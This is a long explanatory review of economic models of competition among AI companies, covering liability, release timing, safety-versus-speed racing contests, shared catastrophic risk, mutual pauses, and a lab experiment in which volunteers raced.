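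Insurance does not easily solve the problem. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person would never have to bear without insurance. Governments could require companies to hold insurance or minimum assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such rules can shut out companies with few assets. He also found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are.

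The largest AI companies may be judgment-proof too. An article in Lawfare notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and argues that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could cause more damage than any AI company could pay for. If so, size affects the incentive most for harms that an incumbent could pay for and a challenger could not. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make the companies with the most advanced systems jointly liable for whatever a failed company cannot pay. Those companies would then lose money from a rival's catastrophe, even if they also gained customers.

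### Why a challenger may wait

A small company can also have more to lose than its assets. Suppose the owners of the company with $100 million value it at $1 billion because they expect large future profits, and a serious accident would close it. The test in the example lowers the chance of losing that $1 billion by one percentage point, so it is worth $10 million to the owners, far more than it costs. A large company might survive the same accident by relying on its other products. This argument is weaker for a start-up that is about to run out of money, because its owners may lose everything whether they test or not.

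Business customers can also make an early release less useful. A bank choosing an AI system may accept a familiar supplier's record as evidence of safety, but ask an unknown supplier for test results or an outside audit. If the unknown supplier cannot sell without that evidence, it gains little by skipping the tests to release early. Ordinary users of a free chatbot rarely ask for such proof. A challenger selling to businesses may therefore be more cautious than one offering entertainment to the public, even if both have the same assets and technology.

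These arguments lead to opposite conclusions, and theory alone cannot show which is stronger. A start-up with little money, a consumer product and no established business has the most reason to hurry. A start-up with valuable prospects and demanding customers may test for longer than the incumbent.

### Two companies, two periods

Choi and colleagues first model a single company whose new AI product has an unknown defect with probability λ. The company can release the product in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. In each period a safe product earns the company a profit of 1 and gives consumers a further benefit *C*. An unsafe product causes harm *D*, of which the company pays *L* in liability.

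If the company releases the product in the first period, it learns whether the product is safe and withdraws an unsafe one before it does more harm. If the company waits, it can test the product privately. The test detects an unsafe product with probability β and never gives a false alarm, so a clean result lowers the chance that the product is unsafe but doesn't rule it out. For example, if the product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe and β is 80 percent, a clean result lowers that chance to 23 percent.

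The company's incentives match society's when

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

If consumers gain *C* dollars for every $1 of profit, the company receives 1/(1 + *C*) of the total benefit and should pay the same fraction of the harm. For example, if consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay a quarter of the harm. If its liability is lower than this, it releases products that society would prefer it to hold back, and if its liability is higher, it holds back products that society would want.

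When there are two companies, the right liability can align their combined profit with society's interests, but it does not stop each company from pursuing its own profit instead. Choi and colleagues therefore compared what two competing companies do with what they would do if they coordinated their release dates to maximise combined profit.

The two companies are identical. If both sell in the same period, they split the market equally. If one releases first and its product is safe, it keeps a market share *k*, greater than half, after the other enters. The products' risks may be correlated. A correlation ρ of 0 means that one product's safety gives no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both are safe or both are unsafe. The analysis focuses on products that would lose money on average in a single period, because otherwise both companies would release immediately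 whether or not they competed.

### Releasing too early

The pressure to hurry is easiest to see when tests are perfect, because then neither company needs to release a product to learn whether it is safe. Suppose a safe product earns $100 million in each period, an unsafe one costs its maker $80 million in liability, and each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. A company that releases alone in the first period loses $8 million on average. If both release, they split the market and each loses $4 million on average. If they coordinated, they would wait for the test results and avoid these losses.

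But suppose the company that goes first keeps 73 percent of the market. If both products prove safe, its head start is worth $23 million in the second period, compared with an equal split. How much this adds on average depends on how likely both products are to be safe:

- With independent risks, both are safe 16 percent of the time. The head start is worth $3.7 million on average, less than either loss, so both companies wait.
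- With a correlation of 0.5, both are safe 28 percent of the time and the head start is worth $6.4 million. This covers a $4 million loss but not an $8 million one, so each company releases if it expects the other to release and waits if it expects the other to wait.
- With identical risks, both are safe 40 percent of the time and the head start is worth $9.2 million. Each company releases early whatever the other does.

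In this model, when two companies face identical risks, they race to the bottom. Both release early, although both would make more by waiting. When the correlation between their risks is 0.5, they may race only because each fears that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", and find that it leads companies to release too soon under a much wider range of conditions.

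*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems (2026)*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, two companies improve their products over time but can gain by releasing first. They release earlier than would be best for society.

Both results depend on a lasting first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues warned may not exist in AI. A different Lawfare article raises the same doubt, partly because AI products show few network effects that protect a leader. A network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it, as with a telephone system. Choi and colleagues point instead to user data, switching costs and AI systems that speed up their makers' own research as sources of advantage. If these advantages are small, *k* is close to one half and a head start gives little benefit.

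### Waiting for the rival

When tests are imperfect, the companies learn more about a product's risks after its release. If their products also have identical risks, each company would prefer that the other release first.

Suppose safe products earn $100 million a period, unsafe ones cost their makers $100 million, and there is a 60 percent chance that both companies' products are unsafe. Tests detect 75 percent of unsafe products, and a company that releases first keeps 60 percent of the market. The table gives one company's average profit over the two periods, in millions of dollars, calculated from the formulas of Choi and colleagues.

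| | Rival releases first period | Rival waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company releases first period | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Company waits | 16.0 | 6.9 |

Waiting is better for the company whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, the company can follow a success and avoid repeating a failure. But if both wait, they make about $13.8 million in total, rather than the $20 million they would make if at least one released. Each holds back, hoping to learn from the other's release, and Choi and colleagues call the result "insufficient entry".

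The result is worse than it could be for the companies' profits, but not necessarily for society. In the model, if an unsafe product would do enough harm and the two periods matter equally, society does best when both companies wait. In that case, the companies' reluctance to go first may protect the public.

In the model, when liability equals one period's profit and both periods matter equally, the companies' choices depend on the chance that a product is unsafe. Below 50 percent, both companies release at once, which also maximises their combined profit. Above 50 percent, they may race when they would do better to wait, and at higher risks they may wait when they would do better to release. Above about 73 percent, neither would release early even if they coordinated.

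The risk at which companies switch from racing to waiting depends on the first-mover advantage. It is about 58 percent if the leader keeps 70 percent of the market, and about 64 percent if it keeps 90 percent. Within each range, the problem arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. These boundaries exclude races driven by fear of missing out, which can also happen at higher risks.

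The percentages seem high because liability is low in this case. A single company considering one period, with no chance to test, breaks even when the risk is 1/(1 + *L*), which is 50 percent if liability equals one period's profit and 10 percent if it is nine times that profit. The order of the two problems is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

The model cannot show whether the smaller company would release first, because its companies are identical. Shavell's argument suggests how size might matter. If an incumbent would pay the full liability of 1 and a challenger could pay only a quarter of it, the incumbent would break even at a 50 percent risk and the challenger at 80 percent, so the challenger would release products that the incumbent would not. The owners' fear of losing the company and customers' demand for proof of safety could each narrow this gap.

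### How similar products change the gain

In this model, when one company's product fails and the other's is safe, the second company can take the whole market. This is the strongest form of the claim that companies gain when their rivals fail. How often it happens depends heavily on how correlated the two products' failures are.

Suppose again that each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe and that tests detect 80 percent of unsafe products. One company releases while the other waits and tests. The middle column of the table gives the chance that the released product fails and the waiting company's product is safe. The last column gives the chance that the waiting company's product is unsafe, given that its rival has failed and its own test found no problem.

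| Correlation | First fails, waiting company's is safe | Waiting company's is unsafe despite clean test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 24% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 64% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

If the companies' risks are independent, the waiting company learns nothing about its own product from its rival's failure. It can trust its test as much as before, and if it releases, it has the market to itself. Choi and colleagues find that this prospect can discourage early release. If going first brings no lasting advantage, both companies may delay release in the hope that the other will fail and leave the market.

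If the two products' risks are identical, the rival's failure proves that the waiting company's product is also unsafe. The waiting company avoids the cost of a failed release but gains no customers. If the risks are only partly correlated, it has to weigh the rival's failure against its own clean test. If liability equals one period's profit, it releases when the risk in the last column is below 50 percent, so it would release at a correlation of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

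When companies' products are similar, a challenger is less likely to gain from an incumbent's failure, but a race is more likely, because a head start is an advantage if both products turn out to be safe. A market of near-identical products could therefore have hurried releases even if few companies gain when another fails.

AI products are probably more alike in some kinds of failure than in others. Language models in general tend to invent facts, so one chatbot's errors are a reason to doubt the others. But when a company uses private messages without consent, its rivals may not be doing the same. A challenger therefore seems better placed to gain from a rival's privacy scandal than from its factual errors, provided customers can tell that the challenger treats their data differently.

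Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, as a way to reduce first-mover advantages. But if many companies build on the same few models, their systems may become more similar and inherit the same defects.

### When only some customers leave

Real products rarely vanish after a failure, and most customers may stay. A simple example shows how much a challenger might gain if a few leave. It treats shares from a survey of AI users as numbers of people. Of 98.2 users, 58.2 use the incumbent's product, 7.0 use the challenger's and 33.0 use others.

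Suppose 5 percent of the incumbent's users, or 2.91 people, leave after a failure. If they divide among the other companies in proportion to existing shares, the challenger receives 7.0/40.0 of them, or about 0.51, and its user base grows by 7.3 percent.

Contagion could cancel this gain. If the same failure made 7.3 percent of the challenger's original users give up on AI products, the challenger would end up where it started. If fewer gave up, it would still gain something, and if more did, the incumbent's failure would hurt the challenger too.

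The assumption about where users go matters a lot. Those who leave a company over safety might prefer a challenger known for caution, or they might choose another large company because they have heard of it.

| Where the 2.91 departing users go | Challenger's gain | Growth, and contagion loss that cancels it |
|---|---:|---:|
| All to other companies | 0 | 0% |
| Half stop using AI, the rest divide by existing share | 0.25 | 3.6% |
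| All divide by existing share | 0.51 | 7.3% |
| Challenger gets twice its proportional share | 1.02 | 14.6% |
| Half to the challenger | 1.46 | 20.8% |
| All to the challenger | 2.91 | 41.6% |

If departing users split among rivals in proportion to existing share, every rival grows by the same percentage. That percentage depends on how large the failing company is compared with all its rivals together, so the effect is much weaker when the challenger fails instead of the incumbent. If 5 percent of the challenger's users left and split in the same way, the incumbent would gain about 0.22 users, or 0.4 percent. Contagion would cancel that gain if it drove away just 0.4 percent of the incumbent's own users, so a small rival's failure could easily leave the incumbent worse off.

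## Theory of racing: how rivals change spending on safety

Models of release timing, such as that of Choi and colleagues, take a product's risk as given and predict when a company will release it. In other models, companies choose how safe to make the product by dividing their resources between safety and speed. Most of these models support the claim that competition makes releases less safe, but in some, competition makes them safer under plausible conditions.

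### A small contest

Suppose *n* companies each have one unit of resources. Each puts a share *x* into speed and the rest, 1 − *x*, into safety. A company's chance of winning the market is its speed divided by the total speed of all the companies, so a company twice as fast as its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner's product is safe with probability 1 − *x*. A company gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe product and 0 otherwise.

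If a company's rivals put *S* into speed between them, the company earns on average

*x* / (*x* + *S*) × (1 − *x*).

More speed raises the chance of winning but lowers the chance that the win is safe. Setting the derivative to zero gives the company's best choice:

*S* = *x*² + 2*xS*.

If all the companies choose the same *x*, then *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this and dividing by *x* gives

*x* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1).

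In this model, the risk that the winner's product fails is 33 percent with two companies, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five, and it approaches 50 percent as more companies join. A company without rivals would put almost everything into safety, because it would win at any speed.

In the two-company case, if the rival puts a third of its resources into speed, a company earns 0.33 on average by doing the same, but only 0.30 by raising its share to a half or cutting it to a fifth. Both companies would do better if they slowed down together. If each put 1 percent into speed, each would win half the time, almost always safely, and earn about 0.50. But either could then raise its share to 9 percent, win nine times in ten and earn 0.82. Neither can trust the other to stay slow, so the contest is a race to the bottom.

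The result depends on several assumptions. Speed alone decides who wins, and going faster directly reduces safety. Customers cannot see how safe a product is before they choose it. The losing companies neither gain nor lose anything, whether the winner's product is safe or fails. A winner whose product fails pays no damages, and its customers do not move to a rival. The companies are identical and choose only once, without seeing what the others do.

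Another assumption of the contest is that doubling a company's speed doubles its odds of beating a rival. If doubling its speed quadrupled those odds, two companies would each put half their resources into speed, and the risk would be 50 percent instead of 33 percent. How much speed improves the odds of winning can therefore matter more than the number of companies racing.

### Hostility, information and the number of teams

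*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners on safety.

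The model also includes *e*, the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the small contest, *e* is effectively 1, because a losing company earns nothing whether a rival succeeds or a disaster occurs.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. These effects balance when

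*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams are less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more, and more careful when skill matters more.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when μ is 2 and hostility is at its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
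| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes this race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1, where *e* is the level of hostility. At that safety level, the second team gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake it. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore has a 30 percent chance of success at maximum hostility (*e* = 1) and a 60 percent chance when hostility is 0.5.

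Adding teams can reduce the risk, even in this model. If μ is 5, hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 10 to 22 percent, because with more teams the top two are more likely to be close in capability.

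The finding about information has not held up well in later models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a 2022 study that found that making capabilities public reduces risk, unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The original model also assumes that the race has one winner and that each team chooses its level of safety only once. But commercial AI developers release new products every few months and can respond to what their rivals do.

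Its account of hostility has been more useful for policy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a promise by the companies that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as reducing hostility. Suppose hostility is 1, the winner gives away half its profits, and companies consider those donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective hostility falls to 0.625, and a leader ahead by 0.5 raises its safety from 50 to 80 percent. The promise has to be credible, however, and it might be hard to enforce against a company that had just built the world's most powerful technology.

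### Whether another company adds risk

In the small contest, each new company brings its own resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead studied companies that divide a fixed pool of resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, when more companies share the pool, more of it goes into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

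The model also has a critical market size, the number of companies below which each one expects to gain from achieving AGI. With more companies than this, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, a company keeps racing because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it took part.

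An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 1 unit, and otherwise the winner gains 1. A company would prefer a world without AGI, where it gets 0. But if its rival is going ahead, the company can expect −0.6 by staying out and −0.4 by joining the race with an even chance of winning, so it joins.

A fixed pool is a strong assumption because a new AI company often brings new investors. The model better describes a large company breaking up, or rivals competing for the same scarce chips and researchers.

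Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competing companies. In that model, the most reckless company determines the chance of a disaster that hits everyone. A company that is more careful than the most reckless one is less likely to win and makes no one safer. All companies therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by whichever one most wants to win.

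A lone developer is safest in this model too, but two rivals can be more dangerous than three or more. In a larger field, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide the winner, but the disaster it might cause is just as bad. If *N* is the number of companies and π is the prize divided by the cost of a disaster, the pressure to be reckless is proportional to

(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π)).

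If winning the prize is worth half as much as avoiding a disaster, this gives a risk of 0.100 for two companies, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. But if the prize is worth three times as much as avoiding a disaster, the risk is 0.30 for two companies and 0.33 for three. Two is the most dangerous number of companies only if the most eager company values the prize less than avoiding a disaster.

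This result warrants caution for two further reasons. First, a newcomer helps only if it is no more eager than the companies already racing, because the most eager one sets the standard for all. Second, maximum recklessness is always a stable outcome in the model, since one company's restraint achieves nothing when the others are reckless. Polborn assumes that the companies will settle on the best stable outcome instead.

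These models give different results for the number of rivals because they make different assumptions about who creates the danger. In the small contest, only the winner's product can fail, and the losers do not care if it does. In Polborn's model, any company can cause a disaster for all of them, so each has some reason to hold back. The small contest seems closer to an ordinary chatbot failure, which mainly hurts its maker, while Polborn's model is closer to a catastrophe that would end the whole industry.

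### More computing power and larger leads

Cheaper computing power could give a company more room for safety work, or it could mainly make its systems more powerful and harder to control. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. As in the small contest, each company's chance of winning is its share of the total, in this case of total performance. The odds that a company avoids a disaster are

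*s* = *A* × *X*^α / *p*^θ,

where *X* is its computing power for safety, *p* is its performance and *A* is a constant. Performance is proportional to the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. The number θ measures how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe.

If the companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a company has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. If it doubles its computing power for both purposes, that chance falls to 74 percent when θ is 2 but rises to 83 percent when θ is 0.5. A tax on chips would therefore make companies safer in the first case and less safe in the second.

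Subsidizing one company's computing power can also raise or lower safety. A large enough subsidy makes the company so hard to beat that it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may only bring it level with its rivals, which makes the race closer and riskier. Even subsidizing a company that is somewhat more cautious than its competitors can reduce overall safety, though the subsidy helps more reliably if the company is much more cautious.

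Askell and colleagues similarly conclude that in a race without a finishing line, where companies keep trying to stay ahead, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. This is an argument for tolerating a dominant company, but only if its lead is secure. The leader's rivals may also become more reckless as they fall behind, and experiments with volunteers have tested whether people do this.

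Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. With few companies, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each company can afford more safety work as well as faster development. Above the critical market size, extra resources make a disaster more likely. They therefore see merit in limiting the number of companies and then supporting those that remain. They also suggest a publicly funded developer that puts safety first and leads private rivals to be more cautious.

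All of these results depend on how much safety a given amount of computing power produces. Jensen and colleagues had good evidence that performance improves steadily with computing power, but for safety they had only results on some benchmarks. Their model also doesn't let companies enter or leave the market, so it cannot show whether a subsidy would drive out rivals or attract new ones.

### Shared disasters and mutual pauses

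The small contest only partly supports the idea that a disaster that hurts every company gives them all a reason to be careful. The table compares the original risk with two penalties, each equal to the value of the prize.

| Companies | No penalty | Every company pays if the winner's product fails | Only the failed winner pays |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
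| 5 | 44% | 29% | 22% |

Companies are safer when they are penalized for their own failures, and also when they share the penalty for a rival's failure, but the shared penalty is less effective. A company that might have to pay for a rival's failure gains less by letting the rival win. Making a company liable only for its own failures makes winning unsafely less attractive without making losing worse. Under either penalty, more companies still mean more risk.

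Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe may not slow a race. In the earlier example, a company expected −0.6 by staying out and −0.4 by joining. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it would expect −6.0 by staying out and −5.8 by joining. Joining would still be better by 0.2, because the extra loss is the same either way. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not work as warnings either, since the winner would still take everything. Enough private liability or sharing of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy at an expected loss.

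Tan's result assumes that the rival will go ahead and that the company cannot reduce the danger by waiting. In the small contest, a company can make the winning product safer by being more careful, so a shared loss does restrain it. If a rival would stop when the company stopped, waiting could prevent the catastrophe.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two companies might both stop advancing. Each can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the companies' maximum speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

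If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both stay level with safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they avoid the risk of disaster. When the risk is constant once they pass the safe level, both do at least as well by holding back if the yearly rate of disaster is at least

(1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year in a race and safety research moves at 40 percent of the companies' maximum speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research reduces growth to 8 percent, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of at least 12 percent a year.

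Restraint also lasts only if companies resist the temptation to cheat by racing ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, a company that falls behind races until it catches up, so a company that cheats can keep its lead only by continuing to race as the danger grows. They find that companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint easier to sustain.

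Secrecy makes cooperation on safety harder, because a company that can hide its progress for several months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When companies keep adjusting their choices, information lets them notice cheating and respond to it. Information had the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams chose only once and it mainly led the weak ones to gamble. Repeated adjustment seems closer to commercial AI development, although companies do not see all of each other's internal work.

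Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: the companies trust each other, all gain a lot if everyone is careful, a careful company loses little if its rivals cheat, a company that cheats gains little, and all lose heavily if nobody is careful. Disasters that hurt every company provide only the last condition, which helps explain why they don't always lead to cooperation.

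The paper by Fudenberg and Koh followed a public call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for developers to slow down. It shows that profit-seeking companies could agree to slow down without being forced, but it covers only two companies. It also assumes that safety research advances by itself, so it cannot show whether rivalry would make companies cut their safety budgets.

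### Splitting the incentive to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, separates the reasons a company has for racing. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer, with the share for safety fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain.

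Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe, and a company in the race requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. This has three parts:

- 0.25 points because the company would rather have its profits sooner.
- 0.50 points because it counts only a third of the danger that it creates and ignores the two thirds that fall on its rivals.
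- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning customers from them.

If the companies decided together, only the first part would remain, and they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. In the race, each company requires a reduction about 33 times as large.

In the main scenario, racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Companies that set a common pace to maximise their joint profits take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. Removing only the contest for customers would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent. Keeping the contest but making each company count all the danger it creates would cut it to 33 percent. The contest and companies' disregard for some of the danger they create strengthen each other, so how much of the added risk each explains depends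 on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common pace.

That share falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. Business stealing is therefore a large part of the incentive in both scenarios, but not clearly most of it.

More companies make the race worse in the main scenario, where the risk rises from 53 percent with two companies to 81 percent with four. But Gan assumes the industry's total danger is fixed at any given pace, so each company in a larger industry takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it adds. If each company's system instead carries a fixed amount of danger, more rivals don't necessarily make every company race harder. Total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, because more systems can go wrong.

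A single careful company has a limited effect. If one of the three slows to the common pace, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where competitors also slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large enough compared with the profits that every survivor keeps, and by speeding up if it is smaller.

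Requiring more safety work also reduces risk less than it first seems to. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, they would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent by cutting customer services. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the companies kept to a common pace with the same safety share. In this version of the racing claim, companies obey the safety rule but cancel part of its benefit by going faster.

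Gan's figures rest on assumptions and should not be read as estimates for real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore whatever the other two parts leave unexplained, including the effect of any reason to race that the model omits, such as prestige or a company's belief that it is safer than its rivals.

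### When rivals make products safer

In the small contest, a lone company is almost perfectly safe, so rivals can only reduce safety. But real monopolies also have reasons to hurry, such as earning revenue sooner. Suppose a safe product's revenue is proportional to the company's speed. A lone company that puts a share *x* of its resources into speed then earns *x*(1 − *x*) on average. This is highest when *x* is one half, so the company puts half its resources into speed and takes a 50 percent risk.

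The effect of adding rivals now depends on what customers can see. The table shows each product's risk if customers split among the companies in proportion to speed, and if they split in proportion to product safety.

| Companies | Customers choose by speed | Customers choose by safety |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 63% | 38% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% |

Competition makes companies better at whatever wins customers. If customers can recognise a safer product and care about it, rivals force each other to spend more on safety than a monopoly would.

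This often fails, partly because buyers find it hard to judge a complex system's safety. Askell and colleagues add that a company may be misinformed about its own product, and that it must care about the customers and regulators it will deal with years from now for this to work. A manager rewarded for this quarter's growth may not care about them.

Liability and regulation can fill some of these gaps. In the small contest, making a winner that fails pay damages equal to the prize halves the risk, however many companies compete. But courts first have to decide who is responsible, and when Askell and her co-authors wrote in 2019, it was unclear who should pay for harm that autonomous systems do to the public. They also discuss facial recognition, which governments could use to suppress political speech. A company might want to prevent that but find that safeguards cost more than they bring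 in. Microsoft asked for regulation that would make its competitors invest in safeguards too.

Customers can also make companies safer by switching to a rival after a failure. In the small contest, a failed winner's customers disappear, which amounts to complete contagion. Suppose instead that there are two companies and all these customers move to the loser if its product is safe. Each company then has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose the race, because a safe product may still win the market later. If failures at the two companies are independent, the risk that the winner's product fails drops from 33 to 24 percent. In this case, the gain claim weakens the racing claim. Rivalry still makes the companies less safe than a lone company would be, but by less than if customers gave up on AI.

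Finally, safety work may improve the product. In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ is low or even negative when safer systems also perform better. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. An AI agent that follows instructions reliably is also safer and more useful to a business. Competition may therefore encourage work on reliability while discouraging work that customers do not notice, such as preventing people from using the system to make weapons.

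### What a model can prove

These models refute some general claims about competition and safety. The small contest shows that companies can cut safety even when all of them would be better off being careful. The version where customers can see safety levels shows that competition does not always have this effect. Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals can slow down without a government forcing them to. Tan shows that the size of a shared disaster may make no difference.

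Researchers have not measured the quantities that determine which of these situations AI companies are in. Hostility toward rivals and the value placed on winning are attitudes of a few executives, who have reasons not to reveal them. No AI catastrophe of the kind in these models has occurred, so researchers must use judgement to estimate its probability. To measure how much speed a company gives up for safety, they would need the company to develop similar systems with different safety budgets and publish the results.

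In Gan's model, even complete data on how hard companies race would show only the product of two quantities, the size of the prize and how much a head start helps to win it, not each one separately. Companies could race equally hard for a large prize when speed barely affects who wins and for a small prize that goes to the fastest company. The remedies differ, though, because sharing profits makes the prize smaller, while making it easier for customers to switch reduces the value of a head start.

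The number of companies is easier to measure, but the models give conflicting predictions about its effect. A historical comparison would not easily show which is right, because as more companies entered the AI market, the technology also became more capable, investment grew and governments introduced new rules.

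## Experiments with people and with language models

Outsiders cannot see how much safety an AI company would give up to beat a rival, but researchers can set up a small race with a known trade-off and watch what the players do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this with paid volunteers. Other researchers have made language models compete for customers, votes and profits.

### A race between two volunteers

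In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

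Only a winner could have an accident, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of an accident, depending on the group, and one who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that chance. Losers kept their points from each round no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe when their rival chooses Safe. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. A player who makes a single Unsafe move against such a rival wins the whole prize and earns about 99 points on average, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both always choose Unsafe, they average 27 points each at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. At 10 percent they average 61, slightly more than if both always chose Safe,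 so players in that version have little reason to choose Safe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' taste for gambling would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice among six gambles in an earlier task did not predict how they played in the race.

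The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) But 69 percent of the players in that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

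The researchers also analyzed data from 338 players in ways they had not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player whose own last move had been Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (the coefficients in the two fullest models were 0.61 and 0.64). That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

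Players may therefore have been copying reckless rivals or defending themselves against them. However, a regression that allowed for lasting differences between pairs put the increase at only 1.3 times, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the association may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

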